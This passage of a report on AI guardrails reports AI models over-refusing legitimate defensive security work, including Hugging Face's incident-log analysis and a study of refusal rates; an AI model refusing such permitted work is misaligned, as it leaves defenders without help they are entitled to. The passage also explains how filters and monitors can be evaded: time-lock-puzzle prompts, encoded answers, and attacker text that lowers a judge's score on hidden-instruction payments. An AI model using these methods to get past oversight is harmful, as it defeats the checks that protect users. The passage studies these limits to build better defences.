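Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

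The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards can turn a phrase such as "appropriate logging" into a list of requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a finished European standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

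Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in early June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment, and that both served Article 12. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has listed ISO/IEC 24970 as being in final production, a stage that takes up to seven weeks. ISO's summary describes "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for recording events. A standard of this kind can specify what a provider should record, but it isn't meant to set an acceptable miss rate.

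CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, plan to publish *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027, which would leave about six months for the Commission's review and for companies to adapt. Their planned date for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European adoption of the international standard, was 14 June 2027. To save time, they decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the first round of comments and voting went well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They will deal with the comments from that round in the next version, so companies may have to follow a standard with known faults for a while.

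Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the standard on quality management as published and the standards on risk management and logging as still in development. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with an optional template for providers. The original Act would have let the Commission make a template mandatory.

### India's techno-legal approach

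India's government describes its approach to AI governance as "techno-legal". At a summit in February 2026, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, said this means "you embed legal requirements right into the technology" during development, deployment and use, according to a news agency report carried by Rediff (*AI Legal Safeguards*). Sood, who chaired the work on the AI governance framework that the electronics and IT ministry released in November 2025, said the idea drew on India's experience with digital public infrastructure, the shared systems people use for services such as identification and payments.

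Sood named no error rate, privacy budget or other numerical limit in the remarks Rediff reported. He accepted that built-in safeguards might slow systems down or make them perform worse, and said those concerns were worth examining. He also wanted the government to look at incentives for adopting such safeguards, which suggests it had not decided to make them compulsory.

How well the approach could work depends on the legal requirement. A developer can build "stop using the data once consent is withdrawn" into a payment system, just as the email assistant's gate enforces revocation. Sood also hoped the approach would help with algorithmic bias, but there someone has to choose which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a difference to allow. If the law leaves these choices open, the developer makes them while writing the code, where the public is less likely to notice them.

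### One blocked payment in the log

Neither approach supplies a ready-made log entry for a blocked payment. Suppose the email assistant proposes to pay a plumber $250, but the plumber's account number has changed and the new one comes from an emailed invoice. The payment is within the $500 daily cap, but a judge that looks for unauthorised payments gives it a score of 62. A useful entry, with invented details, might look like this:

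| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:03:22, from the trusted clock |
| Proposed action | Transfer $250 to "plumber", account ending 4417 |
| Source of the account number | Invoice attached to an email |
| Daily cap, rule version 3 | $0 already sent, $250 after this payment, cap $500: pass |
| Unauthorised payments, rule version 7 | Score 62, threshold 35: fail |
| Judge | Version 2.1, instructions of 12 August |
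| Assistant's model | Version 5.0 |
| Decision | Block |
| Override | Employee 118 approved the payment at 14:20 after phoning the plumber |

The versions matter because a score is hard to interpret without them. If the threshold was 70 until last week, the same payment would have gone through then. If an investigator finds that judge version 2.1 misreads invoices, they can also search the log for every other decision it made.

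An override is useful evidence that the block was a mistake, but the number of overrides is a poor measure of false blocks. Some people will give up or pay from another account instead of asking for approval. Others will approve a payment without checking it, so an override can also cause a loss that the block would have prevented. The log entry should record who approved the payment and why.

The log also needs to record allowed payments and their scores, so that a developer can estimate how many past payments a threshold of 25 would have blocked. The results in use may differ, since an agent may try something else after a block.

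### Chained hashes

A company that has lost money through a faulty gate has a reason to edit its log. Chained hashes make such edits easier to detect. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. Each log entry includes the code of the previous entry, and the program calculates its own code from everything in it. Here is an example with invented codes, much shorter than real ones:

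| Entry | Contents | Code of previous entry | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow $300 to the plumber | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Block $250 to the plumber | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Allow $250 to the landlord | 7e09 | c3d2 |

If someone changes "Block" to "Allow" in entry 2, that entry's code changes to, say, 51bf. Entry 3 still contains 7e09, so anyone who recalculates the codes can see that an earlier entry has changed. The codes don't show who made the change or what the entry originally contained.

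A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later code, which takes a computer very little time and leaves the new log consistent. To prevent this, the company can regularly give the latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor. If the auditor received c3d2 on Monday evening, any later change to the first three entries would produce a different code. The same check reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end. It doesn't detect changes made before the auditor received the code, so sending the code hourly protects much more than sending it monthly.

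Hashes also can't reveal that an entry was false when the program wrote it, or that the program never wrote an entry at all. For example, if the assistant can reach the bank without going through the gate, the payments it makes that way won't be in the log. An auditor could find them by comparing the log with the bank statement.

A log can also let an auditor replay a decision. *Auditable Early Stopping for Agentic Routing* (Akhauri, 2025) describes a program that chooses which tools an agent should use and stops searching when no remaining option could score better. Its log includes the random numbers behind each choice, so an outside program can repeat the search and check every discarded option. An auditor could likewise run judge version 2.1 on the plumber's invoice again and see whether the score is still 62. The provider would have to keep old versions of the judge, and the judge would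 have to give the same answer each time, which language models often don't. Even a perfect replay would show only that the gate followed its procedure, and the payment could still have been legitimate.

### Estimating the misses

A log of blocked actions can't show the miss rate, however complete and well protected it is, because the missed violations are among the allowed actions and look like the rest of them. To estimate the miss rate, someone has to check a random sample of allowed actions for violations.

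Suppose a company's assistants propose 200,000 payments in a month, and the gate blocks 1,000 and allows 199,000. Staff check all the blocked payments and find that 300 were violations and 700 were permitted. They then check a random 2,000 of the allowed payments and find two violations, or 0.1%. That rate implies about 199 missed violations among all 199,000 allowed payments. The estimated miss rate is 199/(199 + 300), or about 40%. The false-block rate is about 0.35%, because the gate blocked 700 of roughly 199,500 permitted payments.

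The estimate of the false-block rate is good, but the estimate of the miss rate is very rough. Finding two violations in a sample of 2,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.012% to 0.36% for the true share. That means between 24 and about 720 missed violations, and a miss rate between 7% and 71%. Even if the staff had found no violations in the sample, the miss rate could have been as high as 50%.

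A larger sample improves the estimate slowly. Staff would have to check about 100,000 payments to find about 100 missed violations, enough to estimate the total number missed to within roughly 20%. At a minute per payment, this would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

Staff mistakes also matter a great deal at such low rates. If staff wrongly label 1 in 1,000 permitted payments as violations, they will find about two false violations in a sample of 2,000 even if the gate missed none.

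The company could use the scores to choose a better sample. Say 9,000 of the allowed payments scored between 20 and 34, just below the threshold, and 190,000 scored lower. Staff check 1,000 from each group and find 18 violations in the first and none in the second. The first group then contains about 162 missed violations, with a 95% range of roughly 96 to 255, which is far more precise than before. But the violation rate in the second group could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 570 more violations. An attacker who knows how to fool the judge will aim for those low scores, so the company can't skip that group.

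### Full logs and privacy

Staff can label allowed actions only if the log contains enough detail to judge them. For the email assistant's personal-data rule, they would have to read the emails, so the log would have to keep sentences such as "the woman in flat 4 is back on dialysis" for at least six months. Staff and perhaps an outside auditor could read them. Personal data that the guardrail is meant to stop from spreading could then also leak from the log.

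The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for planning how long to keep logs. This minimum doesn't specify how much text each entry should hold or how much longer than six months is justified.

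One compromise is to decide at random, each time the gate allows an action, whether to keep its full text. If the company in the example kept the text of 1 in 100 allowed actions, it would have about 2,000 texts a month, enough for the sample above, and would log only the score, decision and versions for the rest. But if someone later reported a leaked email, there would be a 99% chance that the log didn't contain its text.

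Chained hashes also make deletion difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The company can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. If it later has to delete someone's data, it can delete the text without breaking the chain. The program should add a long random number to the text before calculating the hash, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a short secret, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible phone number until one matched.

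Akhauri's design avoids storing raw inputs by adding noise to them before they reach the program that chooses the tools. If the program calculates its log only from those noisy inputs and public information, the log adds nothing to ε. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover choices that depend on the raw input, and the log marks those cases. The method suits a program that compares scores, but it wouldn't help staff who need to decide whether an email mentions someone's illness, because noise strong enough to hide the illness would also hide the violation.

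### What to report about a guardrail

A buyer will rarely see the log itself. Ray proposes a minimum that anyone reporting on a runtime guardrail should state, in four parts:

1. **The rules and the facts they rely on.** For the email assistant, the developer would explain what kinds of rule the gate can express, and which facts it takes on trust, such as the time from the clock and the list of approved recipients.
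2. **The miss rate and false-block rate at the setting in use.** "At most 5% of violations missed and at most 10% of permitted actions blocked" is a target that a buyer can check, unlike an AUC.
3. **Whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it.** If it can, the developer should run the same tasks with and without the gate. In 389 such pairs, one of Ray's gates stopped 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 22 attacks succeeded only when the gate was there. A log of the gated runs alone can't separate these effects.
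4. **The basis of any statistical guarantee.** The developer should describe the calibration set, explain why new cases should resemble it, and state how far an attacker could raise the miss rate by changing the text the judge reads. If the guarantee is 5% per action and an attacker can add up to 20 percentage points, the guarantee under attack is only 25%.

The fourth part is the hardest to supply because the guarantee needs a proven maximum for how many points an attacker can add, and trying many attacks shows only that an attacker can add at least a certain number. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks and to have their accuracy declared, but it doesn't require the provider to publish that maximum.

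## Why can no guardrail enforce every rule about content?

For some rules about content, no judge, however good, can eliminate both misses and false blocks. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) identify these rules in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, using classic results about the limits of computation.

### The theorem and its proof

Amer and colleagues treat a rule as a set of forbidden texts. A rule is decidable if an algorithm can determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the rule forbids it. They prove that, for a language model that can produce every finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule is decidable.

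If the rule is decidable, the developer can use the deciding algorithm as the gate. For the other direction, suppose a perfect gate exists and someone wants to know whether the rule forbids a particular text. They could find out like this:

1. A program tries every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until the model produces that text. The search always succeeds, because the model can produce every text.
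2. The program gives the gate the text and the prompt that led to it.
3. If the gate blocks the text, the rule forbids it. If the gate passes it, the rule permits it.

The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it always ends, so these steps are an algorithm that decides the rule. An undecidable rule therefore can't have a perfect gate.

The proof doesn't depend on how the gate works, so the limit also applies to a gate that is itself a language model. Even if a gate makes random choices, for any undecidable rule there is some text on which it gives the wrong answer at least half the time.

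The second part of the theorem is that every gate for an undecidable rule is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a gate were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of those texts with the right answers, and the gate would then make no mistakes, which is impossible. If a gate blocks every forbidden text, its only mistakes are permitted texts that it blocks, so it must block infinitely many of them. Likewise, a gate that never blocks a permitted text must let through infinitely many forbidden ones.

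If a rule forbids infinitely many texts, buyers also cannot have a tool that always determines from any given gate's code whether the gate catches all of them. This is true even of simple, decidable rules, although a developer may still be able to prove that one particular gate is correct.

### Four rules, from banned phrases to harmful instructions

Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable. A program reads the text once, character by character, and tracks how much of each phrase it has matched. It can also use a little context, for example by banning "bomb" unless the next word is "disposal". The gate enforces the list exactly, though a writer can often get around it by choosing other words.

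The rule "no false statements of arithmetic" is undecidable. A program can check individual calculations, such as 17 × 23 = 391, but some statements are about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Testing numbers one by one could find a counterexample, but confirming the statement requires a proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms includes basic arithmetic and can be listed by a machine, it can't settle every statement of this kind. A perfect gate would contradict this result, because a machine could use it to list all the true statements and take them as the axioms.

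A developer could still build a gate that blocks every false statement by requiring each statement to come with a formal proof from true axioms. But the gate would also block infinitely many true statements that have no proof from those axioms. A rule limited to arithmetic statements that use addition but not multiplication avoids this problem, because an algorithm can determine whether any such statement is true.

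The rule "no program that deletes files when run" is undecidable too. For any program P that leaves files alone, we can write a second program that runs P and then deletes a file. The second program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so a gate that classified all such programs correctly would reveal whether any given program finishes. No algorithm can do that for every program, which is also why no tool can check every rule that uses two counters. If P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops when it finds one, classifying the second program would require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

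A developer can run a suspicious program in an isolated copy of the system, and if it deletes a file, the developer knows that it breaks a rule against deleting files. If it has deleted nothing after a week, it might still do so later. A rule against programs that delete files within their first million steps is decidable, because a gate can run each program for a million steps and check. But an attacker who knows the rule can evade it by writing a program that waits longer before deleting files.

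Amer and colleagues prove that the rule "no instructions that would lead a reader to cause harm" is undecidable if the reader carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Such an imaginary reader is in effect a computer, so the argument about deleting files applies again. Real people misread instructions, get bored and refuse, and Amer and colleagues state that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion". They also don't claim that it covers every software agent that reads documents.

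With real readers, the first problem is that the rule doesn't describe a definite set of texts until its author says which readers count and how likely the harm must be. The same page about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger someone in despair. Nobody has completely defined which emails the email assistant's personal-data rule forbids either, so its gate needs a fallible judge, even if some good definition would turn out to be decidable.

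### Outputs of limited length

Every real model has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many texts and the theorem doesn't apply. In principle, a guardrail could enforce any well-defined rule exactly by using a table that lists whether each possible output complies.

The table would be far too large to build. A model that writes at most 100 tokens, each chosen from 100,000, has about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Vassilev (2025) similarly argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test every prompt that fits into a current model's input.

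Someone would also have to fill in the table's answers. For an undecidable rule, no algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit. If one could, anyone could judge a text of any length by generating the table that covers it, and the rule would be decidable. A small, fast gate might still work for a particular limit, as it does for banned phrases. Amer and colleagues leave open what resources exact enforcement would require in a given case.

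### Why a fast filter can fail

Most filters that check prompts have much less computing time than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use a cryptographic assumption to construct a model that no such filter can protect.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing, and extra machines don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. In a tiny example where n is 33, a solver who starts with 2 and squares ten times gets the remainders 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The solution is the last remainder, 16.

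The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can use this as a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but the maker can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is so large that nobody else can practically find its prime factors, and the solver has to do a great many squarings.

An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. Language models choose their words partly with random numbers. The attacker has a language model write an ordinary-looking prompt, but replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The model under attack works backwards from the prompt to recover both, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell the prompt from an innocent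 one, because it can't tell the puzzle from random numbers.

The weak point of the argument is that it relies on a model Ball and colleagues built to look for hidden puzzles. Their theorem rules out a fast filter guaranteed to work with every model, but a filter around a particular commercial model might work well. They concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

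A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only if the harm is very hard to work out from the text. Ball and colleagues imagine a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. If the harm is obvious, a filter is easy to build.

The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that auditors should have access to a model's internals, because both theorems concern filters without that access. The theorems therefore don't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads Claude's internals, though the probe could still fail for other reasons.

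### Answers in code

A length limit also doesn't help if the rule covers everything a reader could learn from a text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *LLM Censorship* that a forbidden answer is just as harmful in code if the reader can decode it. Any innocent text could stand for a forbidden one under some code. If the model can apply any code a user describes, and the gate doesn't know which codes the user can read, the gate has to block everything or nothing. This is compatible with the table of right answers described above, because that table is for a fixed set of texts, while Glukhov and colleagues' rule depends on the reader.

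In practice, a gate that checks the whole conversation can look for instructions to encode the answer, or block text that looks scrambled, but it will also block more legitimate text by mistake. The gate could also allow only answers from an approved list, like the email assistant's templates, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that this makes a model much less useful. They also warn that answers a gate permits separately can together convey something forbidden. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who may use the model and monitoring what users do.

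### Average error and determined attackers

The decidability theorem counts texts without regard to how often they occur. A gate's infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that no user ever sees, so the theorem sets no minimum on its average error. (The bound on hallucination does set a minimum rate, but for what certain models write, not for what a gate lets through.)

Amer and colleagues also show that, for any pattern of use, a gate exists that misses no violations and has an arbitrarily low rate of false blocks. Suppose more than 99.9% of a model's outputs come from some finite collection of texts. A gate that has the right answer for each text in the collection, and blocks everything else, misses no violations and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. This proves only that such a gate exists. To build it, someone would have to label every text in the collection correctly, and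 the collection would be enormous because most long texts occur only once. Still, a gate for an undecidable rule may be accurate enough for ordinary use, and measuring its accuracy would show whether it is.

An attacker will look for the texts on which the gate fails. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the smallest loss from a success. If 1 use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in five succeeds and each success costs at least $50,000, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. This limit holds even if the gate's average error for ordinary users is low.

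NIST announced a stronger-sounding result in June 2026, a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". This can't be literally true of every rule, because a finite program can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly. The unprovable statements in Vassilev's proof are claims that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than some number of bits. A gate can block the prompt without proving any such claim, so the proof doesn't seem to support the announcement. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly. This is still good advice, because no finite number of corrections can make a gate perfect for an undecidable rule.

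### Watching what a program does

A gate can enforce the rule about deleting files if it checks the program as it runs. A monitor of the kind Schneider studied can stop the program when its next action is to delete a file. It doesn't have to predict whether the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever reach the deletion, because the program does no damage before then. The monitor also never stops a program that doesn't try to delete anything.

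Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden sequences of actions, which matches Ray's theorem about gates. As with the transfer cap, the monitor has to observe every action and be able to stop it before it takes effect. Someone also has to specify the forbidden actions as commands a program can recognise. A ban on the "delete" command doesn't cover a program that overwrites a file with blanks.

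Even an exact monitor can have side effects. If it stops a program partway through a job, it may leave a database with only half its records updated.

A monitor loses its advantage when the harm is in the text itself. If a rule forbids sending messages with a certain meaning, the monitor has to judge each message before it goes out, which is the original problem. But if the recipient is software, a monitor can check what that software does next. Suppose hidden instructions in an email lead an assistant to try to pay a stranger $5,000. Even if the judge that read the email missed the instructions, a gate with a $500 cap would still block the payment. For this reason, Amer and colleagues prefer controlling an agent's actions to judging the text that requests them.

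### "Never" as a tolerated error rate

If a rule defines what it forbids by meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues advise against writing it as "the system must never output X". The rule should state which errors are acceptable, at what rate, in what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. "The support assistant must never explain how to destroy company data" might become, with invented figures:

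- On ordinary support requests, the gate misses at most 2% of violations and blocks at most 0.5% of permitted answers.
- When paid testers have 40 hours and can't see the judge's scores, at most 10% of their attempts succeed.
- A named team reviews every complaint about a blocked answer within two days.

Amer and colleagues present this as a recommendation, since the theorem shows that errors will occur but not which ones people should accept. A gate for the "never" version would also make mistakes, with no stated limit on how many were acceptable. This is the reply to the obvious objection that a published tolerance of 2% looks like permission to cause harm. "Never" is still the right word for rules that a program can enforce exactly, such as a cap on payments.

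### The cost of blocking more

Amer and colleagues object to choosing a gate that misses nothing and accepting its false blocks, even when the stakes are high, because a blocked text might be a warning, a remedy or a sign that the rule itself is wrong. Their theorem doesn't show that any of the infinitely many wrongly blocked texts is valuable, and many may be nonsense. Their argument depends on a further requirement, that the gate pass every permitted text whose absence could cause harm. If nobody can say in advance which texts those are, the gate has to pass all permitted texts. It would then be perfect, which is impossible for an undecidable rule. Letting through at least one useful answer for every need may be achievable.

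False blocks are also hard for users to assess, because they can't see the blocked answers. A company may therefore get few complaints even if its filter blocks many acceptable answers.

In July 2026, the AI-hosting company Hugging Face was investigating an attack by autonomous AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first sent the logs to commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the company didn't name the American model it had tried first. This is one company's account of one incident, and the company had an alternative ready. A team without the skill or hardware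 to run its own model might have spent days on the analysis.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often such refusals happen, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three language models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. The refusals came from the models' own training, not from a separate gate, and the count includes vague answers that avoided the useful details.

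The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned the competition or their role as defenders, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them. A provider could instead verify a customer's security staff in advance and have the gate check whether the person asking has logged in as one of them. This check would be exact, but the provider would have to trust the customer's list and the login.

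## Why do limits that passed their tests fail in use?

A limit can fail because the cases change, as Kotte's thresholds did when the questions came from a new source. It can also fail on the kind of case its developers tested. The agent may change its plans when a gate blocks it, or an attacker may alter the text the judge reads. The judge may miss the same things the agent misses, and the harmful action may take a route the limit doesn't cover. The company may also replace the model and keep the old limit.

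### An agent changes its plans after a block

Developers often test a judge on recorded actions. If no gate was running when the agent took those actions, the recordings can't show what the agent would do after being blocked. Ray uses two imaginary systems that each take two actions to prove that this gap matters.

In both systems, the first action breaks a rule with the same probability, say 10%. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't separate violations from permitted actions. If the gate allows the first action, the second never breaks a rule. Recordings made without a gate therefore look the same for both systems, and so do the judge's error rates. The systems differ only after the gate blocks the first action, when system A proposes something harmless and system B proposes a violation half the time.

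Suppose the limit allows no violations. The gate has to block the first action in both systems, and 90% of those blocks are mistakes. It can then allow the second action in system A but has to block it in system B, where half of those second blocks are mistakes. On average, the gate wrongly blocks 0.9 actions per task in system A and 1.4 in system B. A developer with only ungated recordings can't tell which system they have, however many recordings they collect.

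Ray then ran a real agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, through 949 test episodes without a gate and the same number with each of two gates:

| | No gate | Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

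The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but blocking 78% of calls at random would also have stopped many. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, random blocking would have let through about 10 of the 45 attacks. It would probably have ruined far more tasks, though, so the judge was useful. The other gate's smaller reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance.

Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. An agent that can't open the calendar might look in the inbox instead and find an attacker's message there. In the 389 matched pairs of runs mentioned earlier, the more lenient gate stopped 29 attacks but 22 new ones appeared, while the stricter gate stopped 34 and 5 new ones appeared. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what the agent does. Some of them could be due to chance, because a language model can act differently each time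 it runs. Comparing two sets of ungated runs would show how many attacks come and go without any gate.

A gate can take the consequences of a block into account. The earlier threshold of a 1 in 1,001 chance, for a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false block, assumes that a block has no later effects. Ray's full rule adds them. Suppose a block raises the chance that a later violation gets through by 5 percentage points. That costs as much as 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, false blocks. If p is the probability that the current action is a violation, the gate should block only when

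1,000p − (1 − p) ≥ 50

which means p must be at least 5.1%, about fifty times the earlier figure. To use this rule, a developer needs to know how the agent responds to blocks, which requires running it with the gate on.

A gate also works better when it can use a record of what has already happened. Ray calculated the smallest penalty for blocking that would keep the risk at 5% in an invented two-step model of an agent that retries. The penalty was 1.137 with a fixed threshold and 0.551 with a gate that could use the full record up to that point.

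A simpler remedy is to end the task, or pass it to a person, after the first block. The agent then can't try another route, but every false block takes a whole task away from the agent. With a gate that blocks 78% of calls, staff would do most of the agent's work.

### An attacker can change what the judge reads

Along with the proposed action, a judge often reads the text that led to it, such as an email or web page, and an attacker may have written part of that text. The attacker can use it to make a payment look less suspicious without changing the payment itself.

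Ray gives a limit on the damage. Suppose a developer has used ordinary violations to certify that the chance of a missed violation in a task is at most δ. Let H be the number of steps in the task, and η (eta) the largest rise in the miss rate that an attacker can cause by changing the judge's input within some allowed amount. Under attack, the chance of a missed violation in a task is at most

δ + H × η

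or 100% if the sum is larger. The developer allows a miss rate of δ/H at each step, and the attacker can raise it to at most δ/H + η. Adding up H steps gives the formula.

With δ at 5%, the limit works out as follows:

| Steps in the task | η = 0.1 percentage points | η = 1 point | η = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 6% | 15% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 55% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, but the true chance of a miss can be close to them. In the 10-step task with η at 1 point, if every step is a violation, each has the full 1.5% chance of getting through, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or 14%, compared with the limit of 15%.

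To see how large η might be, Ray made one small change, chosen in advance, to the text that 11 judges read about the same 35 violations. With the threshold at the middle of the scale, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the judges. The results for the other three could have been due to chance. An attacker who tried many changes could probably raise the miss rate further. But Ray tested only one threshold, and the miss rate might rise less at a different one.

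A developer who can prove that η is small can allow for it by calibrating the gate to a lower miss rate. Suppose the limit is 5% for a 10-step task, or 0.5% per step, and η is at most 0.3 percentage points at every threshold. If the developer calibrates the gate to a miss rate of 0.2% per step, an attacker can raise it only to 0.5%. This requires at least 499 labelled violations instead of 199, and the gate will block more permitted actions. If η is 0.5 points or more, this method can't work, because the target miss rate would have to be zero or less. The smallest of the eight rises that Ray measured was 40 times as large as 0.5 points.

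The developer also can't just require zero misses. If an attacker can give a violation any score that a permitted action might get, a gate that uses those scores must block everything to catch every violation.

Reducing η itself is more promising. Ray points to Anthropic's classifiers, which work on the judge, and to CaMeL, which changes the architecture around the agent. A developer could also show the judge only facts that an attacker can't write, such as the recipient, the amount and the user's own request, but with less information the judge might make more mistakes on ordinary cases. For the daily transfer cap, η is zero because no wording in an email changes the sum of $450 and $80.

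### The model and its judge can share blind spots

Safety engineers have long worried about common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. A power cut will stop two pumps on the same supply, however reliable each pump is. An agent and its judge may similarly share faults if they are built on similar models that learned from similar text.

Take again two judges that each miss 5% of violations, with a gate that blocks when either one flags an action. If their misses are independent, both miss a violation 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same violations, both miss 5%. For a correlation r between their misses, the joint rate is

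0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

| Correlation between misses | Violations that both judges miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.07 | 0.6% |
| 0.21 | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 5% |

The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its judge, because hidden instructions in an email cause harm only if the agent follows them and the judge misses the result.

The three middle correlations in the table come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They asked language models which of two replies was better and compared the answers with trusted labels. Their main group had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, the ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, or 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21).

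More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose the right reply 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. Buying a second judge from another company may therefore add less protection than a buyer expects.

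Leading and small models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached on their own, so the added variety didn't make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

These judges chose between replies rather than looking for violations, so the correlations are only a rough guide to what a gate would miss. Wrong labels may also explain part of the result. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. If 4% of the labels were wrong, they would account for about half the errors recorded for a judge that scored 92%. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. The leading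 models make far fewer errors, so their results are probably more sensitive to wrong labels.

Two other studies support the same conclusion but have similar weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a different kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could be the cause, but so could unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the people who supplied the marks, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

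*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered "50%" would have a correlation of 1. The reported correlations therefore overstate how similar the models' own mistakes are.

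A developer can avoid guessing the correlation by treating the two judges as one gate, running both on the same labelled violations and counting how many get past both. Certifying a joint miss rate of 0.25% by conformal risk control requires at least 399 labelled violations. Multiplying 5% by 5% may appeal to developers because it requires none. A second check of a different kind, such as the $500 cap, is often better than a second language model.

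### A harmful action can take a route the limit doesn't cover

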